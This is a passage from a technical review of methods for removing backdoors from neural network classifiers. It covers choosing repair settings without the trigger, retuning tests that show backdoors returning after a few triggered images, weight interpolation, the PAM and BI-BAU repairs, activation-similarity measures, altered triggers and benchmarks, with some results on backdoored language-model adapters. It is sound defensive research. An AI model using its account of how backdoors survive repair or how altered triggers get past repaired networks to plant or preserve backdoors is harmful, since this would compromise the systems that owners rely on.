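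The threshold causes some false alarms. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, a threshold of two standard deviations would flag at least one class in about one in five clean ten-class networks, and in nearly two thirds of clean networks with 43 classes. Wang, Yao and colleagues had no false alarms on clean networks, but they tested only a handful. On the backdoored network that recognizes 1,283 faces, they wrongly flagged 23 classes besides the real target.

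Acting on a false alarm may do little damage if the repair is gentle. Retraining against the wrongly flagged faces lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Arazzi and Nocera's full procedure unnecessarily repaired 12 of 48 clean networks, lowering their accuracy by 2.7 points on average and at most 4.7. I-BAU, however, lowered accuracy by at least 20 points on average when run on clean CIFAR-10 networks.

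Jindal and colleagues recommend using a few clean and backdoored networks of the same kind to set the threshold. This is practical for prompt-tuned CLIP, where only a small network needs training. An owner who downloaded a large classifier because training one was too expensive could not easily train these comparison networks.

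## Choosing clean data and settings without seeing the attack success rate

Every repair method has at least one setting that controls how much it changes the network. In plain fine-tuning, this is the number of passes over the clean set. In ANP, it is the mask threshold below which the method removes a unit, and in D3, it is the penalty weight λ. If the network changes too little, the backdoor keeps working, and if it changes too much, the network loses accuracy. The attack success rate (ASR) would show at which setting the backdoor stops working, but the repairer cannot measure it without the trigger.

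In this invented example, a repairer runs one method at six strengths on two backdoored networks, and clean accuracy is the same for both. Only an evaluator can see the last two columns.

| Strength | Clean accuracy | ASR, network 1 | ASR, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no repair) | 93.8% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 93.9% | 97% | 99% |
| 2 | 93.4% | 62% | 98% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 8% | 91% |
| 4 | 92.2% | 3% | 74% |
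| 5 | 90.5% | 1% | 12% |
| 6 | 86.0% | 1% | 4% |

A repairer who keeps the most accurate network chooses strength 1, which barely weakens either backdoor. A repairer who chooses the strongest repair with at least 92% accuracy uses strength 4, which nearly removes the backdoor from network 1 but leaves the trigger working on 74% of images in network 2. Any rule based only on clean accuracy gives the same strength for both networks, although an evaluator who sees the attack success rate would choose a different strength for each.

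The same thing happens with real methods. Raising D3's penalty weight, for example, slightly improved clean accuracy on the Blended network but left more of the backdoor in place.

### How knowledge of the trigger gets into published tests

Song and colleagues report that they listed the candidates for each method in advance, such as nine stopping points between 1 and 100 passes for fine-tuning and eight thresholds for ANP. They then kept the most accurate candidate with an ASR of at most 10%. In the invented example, this rule gives strength 3 for network 1 and 6 for network 2.

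The rule suits a study of damage to individual classes, but it guarantees a low attack success rate, so the reported rates don't show what an owner would get.

Even with this help, 28 of the 162 runs (six methods, three attacks and three data sets, with three runs of each combination) failed to produce a candidate with an ASR of 10% or less. Song and colleagues averaged only the runs that had an acceptable candidate. Their ASR of 9.45% for NAD against WaNet on CIFAR-100, for example, comes from one of the three runs.

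Other papers differ in how closely they fit the settings to the attack. Li and colleagues use a separate RNP threshold for each backdoored network, while Iwahana and colleagues use one setting per method and data set. A shared setting gives the repairer less of an advantage, even if the researchers looked at ASRs when choosing it, because they cannot fit it to each backdoor separately.

An evaluator can measure how much seeing the ASR helps by reporting results for both the network that a rule fixed in advance would select without the ASR and the network that someone watching the ASR would select. For network 1, choosing by accuracy alone gives an ASR of 97%, and Song and colleagues' rule gives 8%. Reporting the ASR and clean accuracy at every candidate setting would let readers apply their own rule.

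### Choosing a setting without the trigger

The owner can set a minimum clean accuracy in advance, such as 92% on CIFAR-10, and choose the strongest repair that meets it. This requires no knowledge of the attack and makes explicit how much accuracy the owner is willing to lose. It also favours strong repairs, whereas the most accurate candidate is often one that barely changes the model.

Removing some backdoors lowers accuracy more than removing others. When Liu and colleagues stopped fine-pruning at a similar loss of accuracy in each network, they removed the backdoor from the face recognition network but only weakened the one in the traffic sign network. A stronger setting does not always remove more of the backdoor, as Wu and Wang found when they increased the number of search steps in ANP.

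The owner also has to measure accuracy on images that the repair did not use. Suppose they set aside 500 of their 2,500 clean images. At 92% accuracy, the 95% interval is about ±2.4 points, so they could not reliably tell a network at 91% from one at 93%. Comparing results on the same images before and after the repair is more precise. If 20 of the 500 classifications change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy is about ±1.8 points.

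**Default settings.** An evaluator who uses a method's published defaults throughout measures what an owner who follows the instructions would get. The evaluator can't tune the settings to the attack under test, but the developers may have used ASRs to choose the defaults. The defaults also may not suit a network that differs from the ones the developers used, as with CLP's threshold on VGG-16.

**Planted backdoors.** A repairer can plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the network, and use it to choose the setting:

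1. Copy the suspect network, and choose a trigger and a target class.
2. Fine-tune the copy on clean images, after adding the trigger and the target label to some of them.
3. Check on other images that the planted backdoor works and that clean accuracy has not fallen much.
4. Repair the copy at each strength, and record the planted trigger's ASR and the clean accuracy.
5. Repeat with other target classes and other kinds of trigger, such as a faint overlay and a warp.
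6. Repair the original network at the weakest strength that removed every planted backdoor.

The repairer can then choose by ASR without knowing the attacker's trigger, but the attacker's backdoor may be harder to remove than the planted ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the TrojAI programme's final report, explains that networks fine-tuned from one source tend to keep similar weights, while training from scratch produces more varied ones. A backdoor added by brief fine-tuning may therefore use the weights differently from one learned from the start of training.

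TrojAI's tests of backdoor detectors show that tuning on known backdoors may not work for other networks. Teams developed their detectors for one round of image classifiers, and the evaluators later ran them on networks from two other rounds. One team's detectors did well on the round they were built for and poorly on the other two. Another team's later detectors did well on two rounds and reasonably well on the third. These programs detected backdoors rather than removing them, but repair settings tuned on one group of networks could fail on another in the same way.

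The repairer can reconstruct a trigger before the repair and then check how often the reconstructed pattern still works at each repair strength. If it still works much better than patterns found for other classes, the repair is probably too weak. If it stops working, that is much weaker evidence that the repair is strong enough, because the real trigger may still work, as it did in the pruning test with Neural Cleanse. A pattern that the repairer used for training is an even poorer check, because the network has learned to ignore it.

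Planted backdoors are probably the most informative of these options, because only they let the owner test the repair against a known trigger. The owner can also set a minimum clean accuracy, and should try another method if no setting removes the planted backdoors while meeting that minimum.

### How many clean images, and from where

Researchers usually repair networks with a clean set 5% the size of the training set, but several methods have worked with between 100 and 500 images. However, according to the code documentation for *I-BAU*, all the methods its developers compared it with failed at 100 images.

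The source of the images also matters. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared five kinds of clean set:

- "seen" images from the network's own training data, without the ones the attacker altered;
- "reserved" images from the same data set, which the researchers had kept out of training;
- images with changes in brightness that the network had not met in training;
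- synthetic images from generative models;
- for CIFAR-10, photographs from ImageNet, shrunk to the same size.

They tested seven attacks at a 10% poisoning rate and seven repair methods, and ran each experiment five times with a clean set of 5%. The table gives the clean accuracy of a PreAct-ResNet18 with a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 after repair.

| Clean set | ANP | Neural Polarizer | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | FST | SAU |
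|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 89.03% | 87.85% | 88.72% | 90.20% | 86.53% | 86.79% |
| Changed brightness | 86.91% | 87.58% | 88.23% | 89.72% | 86.31% | 87.58% |
| Synthetic | 88.44% | 87.30% | 86.19% | 87.82% | 85.04% | 88.50% |
| ImageNet | 82.74% | 84.33% | 76.42% | 79.66% | 77.55% | 79.87% |

The ASR was at most 3.23% in all 24 cases, so the source of the images made little difference to removing this backdoor. But it had a large effect on accuracy, which was between 3.5 points (Neural Polarizer) and 12.3 points (plain fine-tuning) lower with ImageNet photographs than with reserved images. The two methods that change the fewest parameters, Neural Polarizer and ANP, lost the least accuracy.

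BadNets is one of the easier backdoors to remove. When Wei and colleagues used FT-SAM with ImageNet photographs on a Blended backdoor, the attack success rate was 10.07% and clean accuracy was 80.45%.

Synthetic images worked much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. After FT-SAM, three Tiny ImageNet networks had ASRs below 2%, but their clean accuracy was between 15.39% and 22.02%. On GTSRB, the corresponding accuracies were between 88.41% and 93.42%. An owner with only synthetic images might not notice such damage, because accuracy could be much higher on those images than on real ones. A limit on clean accuracy is useful only if the owner measures it on images like those the network will classify.

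Images from the original training data preserved the most clean accuracy but were sometimes worse at removing the backdoor. For example, plain fine-tuning on these images did badly against the Blended attack, and using images the model had not trained on helped. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images move the weights further from their backdoored values, which fits the earlier explanation of why fine-tuning stalls.

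#### Adapting unfamiliar images

Wei and colleagues also propose a way to make unfamiliar images more useful, called guided input calibration. Before the repair, it adjusts each clean image *x* with label *y* by a small change ε that makes the backdoored network *f* more confident in the correct label:

minimise over ε: *L*(*f*(*x* + ε), *y*), with no pixel changing by more than 0.1

Here *L* is the classification loss. The adjusted images produce features closer to those of the training data, so the repair interferes less with the network's normal classification. With ImageNet photographs and the BadNets network, calibration raised accuracy after plain fine-tuning from 76.42% to 85.06% and lowered the ASR from 1.67% to 1.14%. On Tiny ImageNet with synthetic images, it raised the three accuracies after FT-SAM to between 39.62% and 45.02%.

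Because the backdoored network guides the adjustment, the repair could strengthen the backdoor. For an image of the target class, one way to increase the network's confidence is to add something that resembles the trigger. If the adjustment did this, the repair would train the network on that pattern with the target label. Wei and colleagues limit the size of the change for this reason, and they found no sign of trigger-like patterns in the adjusted images. In some cases, though, the ASR rose slightly, for example from 0.80% to 1.31% after FT-SAM with ImageNet photographs.

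A defender can also choose a method that depends less on where the clean images come from. ETF-FT, a repair from the TrojAI programme, replaces the final layer's weights with a fixed, symmetrical arrangement and fine-tunes the rest of the network. Reese and colleagues report that the clean images don't have to come from the original training set.

#### A clean set that contains triggers

Wei and colleagues knew which images they had altered, so the seen images in their tests were certain to be clean. An owner would have to filter the training data without knowing the trigger and might miss some altered images. The repair would then train the model on images that have both the trigger and the attacker's label.

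A few triggered images left in the clean set could be enough to defeat the repair. Min and colleagues retrained repaired networks on sets of 1,000 images that included a few triggered ones with the target label. They used less than 1% of the images the attacker had altered, or fewer than 50 on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. Within five passes, the backdoor returned in networks repaired by every practical method they tested. They added the triggered images after the repair, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of having them in the clean set during the repair, but it suggests that a clean set with a few per cent of triggered images would be unsafe. Trusted new photographs may therefore be a better choice than poorly filtered training data, even if using them lowers accuracy somewhat.

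### Competitions in which the repairer does not have the trigger

A competition can assign repair and evaluation to different people. In a 2020 contest at NYU, teams submitted a repair script instead of a repaired network. The script took a backdoored network and a validation set as input, and the organisers judged the repaired network by its ASR on triggered test images and its accuracy on clean ones. Teams therefore had to include their method for choosing settings in the script, which the organisers could run on any network.

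The IEEE Trojan Removal Competition of 2022 also asked teams to remove backdoors. IEEE Computer Society (2023) reports that six of the 44 teams beat the best published methods the organisers used as baselines. The winners, from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, achieved an ASR of 0.12% and a "poisoned accuracy" (presumably the same as robust accuracy) of 98.14%. This accuracy is higher than the clean accuracy of any CIFAR-10 network discussed so far, so the test networks probably had an easier task, such as classifying traffic signs.

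The organisers concluded from the entries that many established methods overcorrected and reduced the network's performance too much, and that many worked only on certain data sets or architectures.

Even when organisers withhold the trigger, teams that can submit repeatedly and see their scores can adjust their settings until the ASR falls. The IEEE competition received 1,706 valid submissions, an average of 39 per team, which would have given a team that learned its ASR each time many chances to do this. Some organisers limit attempts. Anti-BAD's *Competition Rules*, for a contest on language models, allow three entries a day in each track during development.

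In TrojAI's detection rounds, teams could submit a program about every 12 hours and see its score on a hidden test set. The evaluators then ran programs on a second hidden set to check whether teams had fitted them to the first. In the image round they examined, the programs did about equally well on both hidden sets, though they often did better on the networks released for training.

NIST, the US standards agency, was the evaluator for the two rounds on backdoor repair listed in its *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation*, one for image classifiers in June 2024 and one for language models in October 2024. Under the rules Reese and colleagues describe, a team's program receives a network with no indication of whether it has a backdoor, and returns a repaired version. The evaluator may also supply clean or triggered images, so the attack success rate stays hidden from the program only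 if the evaluator withholds the triggered ones.

The image round of NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) had a test set of 288 networks, some of them backdoored. NIST also released 288 training networks, so teams could tune their repairs on known backdoors before the test on other networks. This is similar to planting backdoors in a copy, except that the evaluator plants them.

The main score is called Fidelity:

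Fidelity = (fall in ASR ÷ ASR before) × (clean accuracy after ÷ clean accuracy before)

A repair that does nothing to a backdoored network scores 0. The earlier network that labels every image "frog" scores 0.11, although its defence effectiveness rate was 0.58. For a network without a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy the repair preserves.

A clean network left unchanged therefore scores 1, which makes the average over a set of clean and backdoored networks misleading. The October 2024 results for language models, which use a general knowledge test in place of clean accuracy, are an example. The published averages imply that about four in seven of the models had a backdoor, so a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. The best entry scored 0.52, and its average ASR after repair was still 66%. Language models are harder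 to repair than image classifiers in several ways, so these results are weak evidence of how well image repairs work. But they show why an evaluator should report the scores for clean and backdoored networks separately.

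## Testing whether a low attack success rate means the backdoor is gone

The ASR after a repair measures how often one trigger works on one fixed set of weights. A rate of 1% could mean that the network has lost every trace of the backdoor, or that the early layers still detect the trigger but the later ones no longer respond to it. The difference may appear only when someone trains the network further or the attacker changes the trigger slightly.

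Researchers have looked for leftover backdoors by briefly retraining the repaired network on a few triggered images, by comparing its internal activations with those of the backdoored network, and by trying altered versions of the trigger. All three tests require the real trigger, so an owner who doesn't know it could run them only on a backdoor they had planted themselves in a copy of the network.

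### The retuning test

For CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues ran the retuning test as follows:

1. Repair the backdoored network and measure its ASR.
2. Collect 1,000 training images. Add the trigger and the target label to a few of them: 5 for BadNets, 1 for Blended, 10 for SSBA and 2 for LC.
3. Train the repaired network on this set for five passes.
4. Measure the ASR again on test images.

They also retuned a clean control and a network given exact repair, which is fine-tuning on images that carry the real trigger and their correct labels. Exact repair shows how well a repair could work if the trigger were fully known.

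The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning. The "before" column is an average over the four attacks.

| Network | ASR before retuning | BadNets, after | Blended, after | SSBA, after | LC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact repair | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
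| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

Every practical repair looked about as good as exact repair until the model was retuned, but none did afterwards. For the Blended attack, one triggered image among 1,000 was enough to bring the ASR back to between 55% and 100%. Across all their CIFAR-10 settings, Min and colleagues report that the ASR rose by an average of about 82 percentage points for ANP and 85 for FST, while it stayed near 2% for exact repair.

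Retuning did not always bring the backdoor back. On a ResNet-50 with a BadNets backdoor, the ASR after I-BAU and retuning was only 17.94%. With a Blended backdoor at a 1% poisoning rate, the ASR after ANP and retuning was 0.82%, lower than the clean control's 2.77%. But on that same Blended backdoor, the ASR after retuning was above 95% for I-BAU, FST and BTI-DBF.

### Whether fast relearning proves that a backdoor remains

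The clean control is the main reason to think that the repaired networks retained some of the backdoor, because the same few images barely affected a network that had never learned the trigger.

The size of that head start depends on the number of triggered images used for retuning. Min and colleagues kept this number small partly because using ten BadNets images instead of five would sharply raise the ASR of even a clean network. With ten images, a high ASR after retuning would be weak evidence of a leftover backdoor.

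The result also depends on when training stops. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) ran a similar test on language models with a backdoor in a LoRA adapter. They trained each repaired adapter on five triggered examples, and did the same with a new adapter on a model that had never had a backdoor. After one pass, the ASR was between 92% and 100% for most of the repairs they tested and 0% for the new adapter. After two passes, it was 100% for both, so an evaluator who measured the ASR only then would have found no difference. The training loss during the first pass also differed, at 0.399 for a repaired adapter and 2.270 for the new one.

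Fu and Gao also found that an adapter trained on harmless data reached only 41.7% after two passes. It had no backdoor to remove, yet it resisted the attack better than the untouched model. When they randomly rotated its weights without changing their overall size, the resistance disappeared. Resistance to relearning can therefore come from what a network has learned since, as well as from the absence of a backdoor.

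This makes exact repair harder to use as a benchmark. Exact repair trains the network to give correct labels when the trigger is present, so it may resist relearning even if traces of the backdoor survive. In the Blended test above, exact repair ended with a lower ASR than the clean control. The clean control is the better reference for judging whether a backdoor is gone, and exact repair is the better one for judging how much protection a repair can give.

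Fast relearning can also have more than one cause. The early layers may still detect the trigger, which most people would call a dormant backdoor, or the repair may have made the network easier to retrain in general. An evaluator could check by retuning the repaired network and a clean network on a trigger that neither has been trained on. If the repaired network learns the new trigger as quickly as the old one, and the clean network learns it more slowly, the speed has little to do with the old backdoor. It would also help to report the ASR at several doses and after every pass for both networks.

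An attacker who can freely retrain a network has little need for a leftover backdoor, because they can plant a new one. The more realistic danger is that an owner repairs a network and later fine-tunes it on new data that happens to include a few triggered images. With the amounts of triggered data Min and colleagues used, this would bring the backdoor back in most of their repaired networks, but it usually wouldn't create one in a clean network.

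### Interpolating between the backdoored and repaired weights

To find out why exact repair held up, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, *W*₀, with those of the repaired one, *W*₁:

*W*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)·*W*₀ + *t*·*W*₁, for *t* from 0 to 1

They measured the ASR at each *t*. With exact repair, it stayed low until *t* fell below 0.2, when more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. With the other repairs, it rose above 20% once *t* fell below 0.5, while exact repair kept it at or below 2% for *t* between 0.2 and 0.5.

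Clean accuracy hardly changed along these lines, so retraining on mostly clean images would do little to stop a network from drifting back towards its backdoored weights, and after an ordinary repair it would only have to move a short distance. Min and colleagues also interpolated between exact repair and the other repairs, and ASR stayed low throughout. They conclude that all the repaired networks lie in the same low-ASR region, but that exact repair moves the network further into it.

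The explanation fits Wei and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning moves a network in a useful direction but stops too early. The evidence is still indirect, because each measurement follows one straight line through a space with millions of dimensions, and retuning does not have to follow that line.

### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues used this analysis to design a repair, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). It trains on the clean set together with images carrying a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. Each update has three steps:

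1. Find the direction from the current weights back to the backdoored ones: *d* = *W*₀ − *W*.
2. Take a temporary step of size ρ in that direction: *W*′ = *W* + ρ·*d*/‖*d*‖.
3. Compute the gradient at *W*′ and use it to update the current weights: *W* ← *W* − η·∇*L*(*W*′), where η is the learning rate.

At *W*′ the network is closer to its backdoored state, so it still misclassifies images with the reconstructed trigger. The gradient there stays large even after the network classifies those images correctly at its current weights, and training continues to move the weights away from *W*₀.

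FT-SAM also computes its gradient at temporarily disturbed weights, but it chooses the disturbance that most increases the loss. The direction mattered. When Min and colleagues combined sharpness-aware minimisation with the triggers from BTI-DBF, the ASR after retuning was still above 92% for all four attacks.

For the ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning, PAM left an average ASR of 2.24%, which rose to only 4.55% after retuning. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR rose from 1.56% to 7.48%, and the repair lowered clean accuracy by almost five points.

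These figures come from settings that differed by attack. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used ρ = 0.9 for BadNets and LC, and ρ = 0.5 for Blended and SSBA. An owner could instead choose ρ by setting a minimum clean accuracy, such as 92%, as they suggest. Their results for the Blended attack show how this would work:

| ρ | Clean accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
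| 0.1 | 94.03% | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 93.64% | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 93.34% | 1.67% | 2.69% |
| 0.7 | 92.12% | 0.50% | 2.62% |
| 0.9 | 91.99% | 1.00% | 0.30% |

An owner who chose the largest ρ with at least 92% accuracy would pick 0.7 and do well. The ASR after repair is almost the same for ρ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, but the backdoor returns nearly four times as strongly with ρ = 0.3.

### A second set of tests, and a repair built to pass them

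In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a separate group, Zhenqian Zhu, Wei and colleagues, repeated the retuning test with more attacks. They used ten backdoors on CIFAR-10, including clean-label attacks and two designed to mix triggered and clean features. They also introduced their own repair, BI-BAU. The table gives averages over the ten attacks.

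| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32% | 97.00% | not tested |
| Exact repair | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.91% | 25.49% | 68.33% |
| ANP | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| RNP | 84.59% | 27.22% | 52.98% |
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% |
| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% |
| BI-BAU | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% |

The main finding held, with the ASR rising steeply after all the earlier repairs, but PAM did much worse than in the original tests. After retuning, models repaired with PAM had an ASR of 58.10% for BadNets, compared with less than 4% in Min and colleagues' tests, and more than 69% for SIG, Narcissus and Refool (whose trigger looks like a reflection). Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues attribute PAM's weakness against such attacks to BTI-DBF, which reconstructs their triggers poorly.

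On one attack, BadNets, ANP did better in the 2026 test than in Min and colleagues' earlier test. The attack success rate after retuning was only 3.60%, compared with 100% before. A stronger repair may explain the difference. ANP lowered clean accuracy by 3.75 points in the 2026 test and by only 0.29 in the earlier one, so it probably removed more of the network in 2026. Whether a method passes the retuning test can therefore depend on its settings.

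In one case, Refool, retuning raised the ASR of even the exactly repaired model from 2.60% to 70.80%, although the retuning set held only two triggered images. Either exact repair had left much of the backdoor in place, or any network can learn a Refool trigger from two examples. Retuning a clean model on the same set would help show which explanation is right. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues report in general terms that clean models resisted retuning, but their comparison gives no separate figures for them.

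The two groups may also have used different numbers of clean images for retuning. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues report using 0.02% of the training set, which would be ten images on CIFAR-10. This may be a misprint, since they say they followed the original procedure, which used 2%.

**How BI-BAU works.** Like SAU, BI-BAU trains the network on altered clean images that fool the original backdoored network. It looks for alterations that act like a trigger without hiding the object in the picture:

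- the backdoored network should give a wrong answer;
- the network under repair should still recognise the true class;
- the image's features should shift in the direction of the backdoored network's final-layer weights.

The repair then trains the network to label these images correctly. One penalty keeps the weights that matter for clean images near their old values, and another encourages change in the weights that matter for the altered images.

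Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using four attacks. Ordinary training on altered images left an attack success rate of 5.32%, which rose to 65.67% after retuning. Adding the parts aimed at the backdoor reduced these rates to 3.00% and 6.82%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.12% to 80.82%. The full method, which also includes the parts that protect clean accuracy, had attack success rates of 1.60% before retuning and 5.50% after, with a clean accuracy of 84.16%.

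BI-BAU comes closest to exact repair in these tests, but it used different settings for the harder attacks, including a learning rate five times higher. An owner could not choose these settings without knowing the attack. BI-BAU also lowered average clean accuracy by about six points on CIFAR-10 and by more than eleven on Tiny ImageNet, where the ASR still rose to 31.91% after retuning. When an attacker made the features of triggered images resemble those of the target class, BI-BAU kept the ASR below 9% after retuning, but clean accuracy dropped from about 92% to 75%.

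### The backdoor existence coefficient

Retuning changes the network it tests. Mingli Zhu and colleagues, the 2024 group whose tests of Neural Cleanse appear above, proposed a measurement that leaves the network as it is. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares the repaired network's activations with those of the backdoored network and a clean one:

1. In each layer of the backdoored network, find the units with a high trigger-activated change.
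2. Run triggered images through all three networks and record the activations of those units.
3. Measure how similar the repaired network's activations are to the backdoored network's, and do the same for the clean network. The similarity score, centred kernel alignment, is high when two networks treat the same pairs of images as alike, and is 1 for identical activations.
4. Rescale the result so that the clean network has a coefficient of 0 and the backdoored network 1.

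If *S*(repaired) and *S*(clean) are the two similarities to the backdoored network in a given layer, then:

coefficient = average over layers of [*S*(repaired) − *S*(clean)] ÷ [1 − *S*(clean)]

Suppose that in one layer *S*(clean) is 0.4 and *S*(repaired) is 0.8. The layer contributes (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67, so by this measure the repaired network is two thirds of the way from clean to backdoored in that layer.

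Mingli Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient often stayed high after the ASR had fallen almost to zero. It was particularly high for FST and lower for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU. They suggest that FST mainly disrupts the backdoor by replacing the final layer. This agrees with the retuning results, in which FST had one of the lowest ASRs before retuning and one of the highest afterwards.

A weakness of the coefficient is that its zero point comes from a clean network trained separately, while a repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights. Some of the similarity between the repaired and backdoored networks may therefore come from their shared origin rather than the trigger. An exactly repaired network would be a useful second reference, because it has the same origin.

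The coefficient can also fall below 0, when the repaired network is less like the backdoored one than the clean network is. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues therefore pass it through an S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1. On their scale, the clean network scores about 0.12 and the backdoored one about 0.88.

Their results show that the coefficient and the retuning test can disagree:

| Repair of a BadNets backdoor | Rescaled coefficient | ASR after retuning |
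|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.62 | 3.60% |
| SAU | 0.17 | 96.90% |
| BTI-DBF | 0.16 | 88.60% |
| BI-BAU | 0.15 | 3.60% |

The coefficient indicated that SAU had removed nearly all of the backdoor and that ANP had left most of it. Retuning ranked the two repairs in the opposite order. The figures may come from different runs of each repair, but that probably doesn't explain so wide a gap. A low coefficient on its own doesn't prove removal, because activations can look clean even when retuning the weights would easily restore the backdoor. Units can also keep responding to a trigger after the rest of the network has stopped using their response.

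### Altered triggers

An attacker who can only send images to a deployed classifier can still change the trigger. Mingli Zhu and colleagues tested slightly altered triggers on repaired CIFAR-10 networks, covering seven attacks and six repair methods. The average attack success rate was 17% with the original triggers and 94% with the altered ones.

Much of that increase would have occurred without a backdoor, because the same search also works on clean networks. The table compares results for clean and repaired networks, both for an attacker who knows the network's weights and for one who can only submit images and see the scores.

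| Network and data set | Clean, weights known | Repaired, weights known | Clean, scores only | Repaired, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% | 41.37% | 53.40% |

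On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the repaired networks were only nine points more vulnerable than the clean ones when the attacker knew the weights, and three points more vulnerable when the attacker saw only scores. Even the three-point gap is doubtful, because the repaired average includes Neural Cleanse, which had left four of the seven backdoors untouched. The other five repairs average 57.6%, practically the same as the clean networks.

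The evidence of a leftover backdoor is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the altered triggers worked on 71% of images for repaired networks and 40% for clean ones. The gap was almost as large when the attacker saw only the network's scores. On average, a repaired network was about 18 points more vulnerable than a clean one when the attacker knew the weights, and 12 points more when the attacker did not. These differences, rather than the 94%, estimate how much the old backdoor still helps the attacker.

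Min and colleagues separated repaired networks from clean ones more clearly by using alterations that vary from image to image. These raised the ASR of repaired CIFAR-10 networks by an average of 66 points and had little effect on clean networks. But they designed the alterations to leave an exactly repaired network unaffected, so the design of the test explains some of that difference. Alterations made for one repair method worked on networks repaired by other methods 32.1% of the time, which matters because an attacker may not know which repair the owner used.

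Later repair papers have begun to run tests of this kind. In Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues' version of Min and colleagues' test, the average ASR was 1.47% for exact repair, 5.75% for BI-BAU, 30.72% for PAM and 45.74% for SAU. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tests altered triggers on GTSRB against its own pruning method, FT-SAM and SAU. The pruning method's ASR stayed below 50% in half the cases, which was about as good as FT-SAM and slightly worse than SAU. All three methods recovered the true class of the altered images about equally often, so SAU's lower ASR meant only that more of the images were assigned to some other wrong class.

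Adding random noise to every incoming image did not stop the altered trigger either. Mingli Zhu and colleagues tried this on a network that had been repaired with FT-SAM after a Blended backdoor attack. When they added enough noise to reduce clean accuracy to about 70%, the altered trigger still worked on 75% of images, compared with 87% without noise.

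## How repairs hold up across attacks, data sets and architectures

Researchers who introduce a repair choose their own attacks, networks and settings, so their results are hard to compare. Even the same method can give different results in different software. Xu and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning settings to BadNets backdoors on CIFAR-10 in two set-ups. In BackdoorBench's software, with a poisoning rate of 10%, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 5% or less in all 11 runs. In their own software, with a slightly different ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%, it did so in one of eight runs, and the average ASR was 37%. Running many repairs under one protocol removes most of these differences.

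### BackdoorBench

The 2024 version of BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, includes code for 20 attacks and 32 defences. The main experiments pair 12 attacks with 16 defences at five poisoning rates, using four data sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet) and four architectures: PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny (a recent convolutional network) and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Wu and colleagues report results for 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations. Some defences cannot run on every network; ANP, for example, needs batch normalisation layers.

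At least six of the 16 defences need the altered training set, because they search it for suspicious images or train a new network on it. Someone who has downloaded only the network cannot use these defences, so their scores are not evidence of how well repair works.

Most defences removed BadNets easily but struggled with Blended, and results were worse on Tiny ImageNet. Xu and colleagues' later runs on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning suggest that how hard Blended is to remove depends on the kind of repair. Plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD reduced the BadNets ASR to 5% or less in every run. The same three methods succeeded in only one of 69 runs against Blended, LF, FTrojanNN and Refool, whose triggers all cover the whole image. ANP, I-BAU and SAU, which change the network more, succeeded against Blended at least half the time.

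The effect of the poisoning rate also varies between repairs. Wu and colleagues found that the ASR remaining after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply, because heavily poisoned networks fit clean images less well and fine-tuning changes them more. Testing only at 10% therefore makes these methods look better than they are at 1% or 5%. The ASR remaining after CLP mostly kept rising, perhaps because more channels carried the backdoor. ANP and I-BAU worked fairly well at all five rates, apart from a few attacks.

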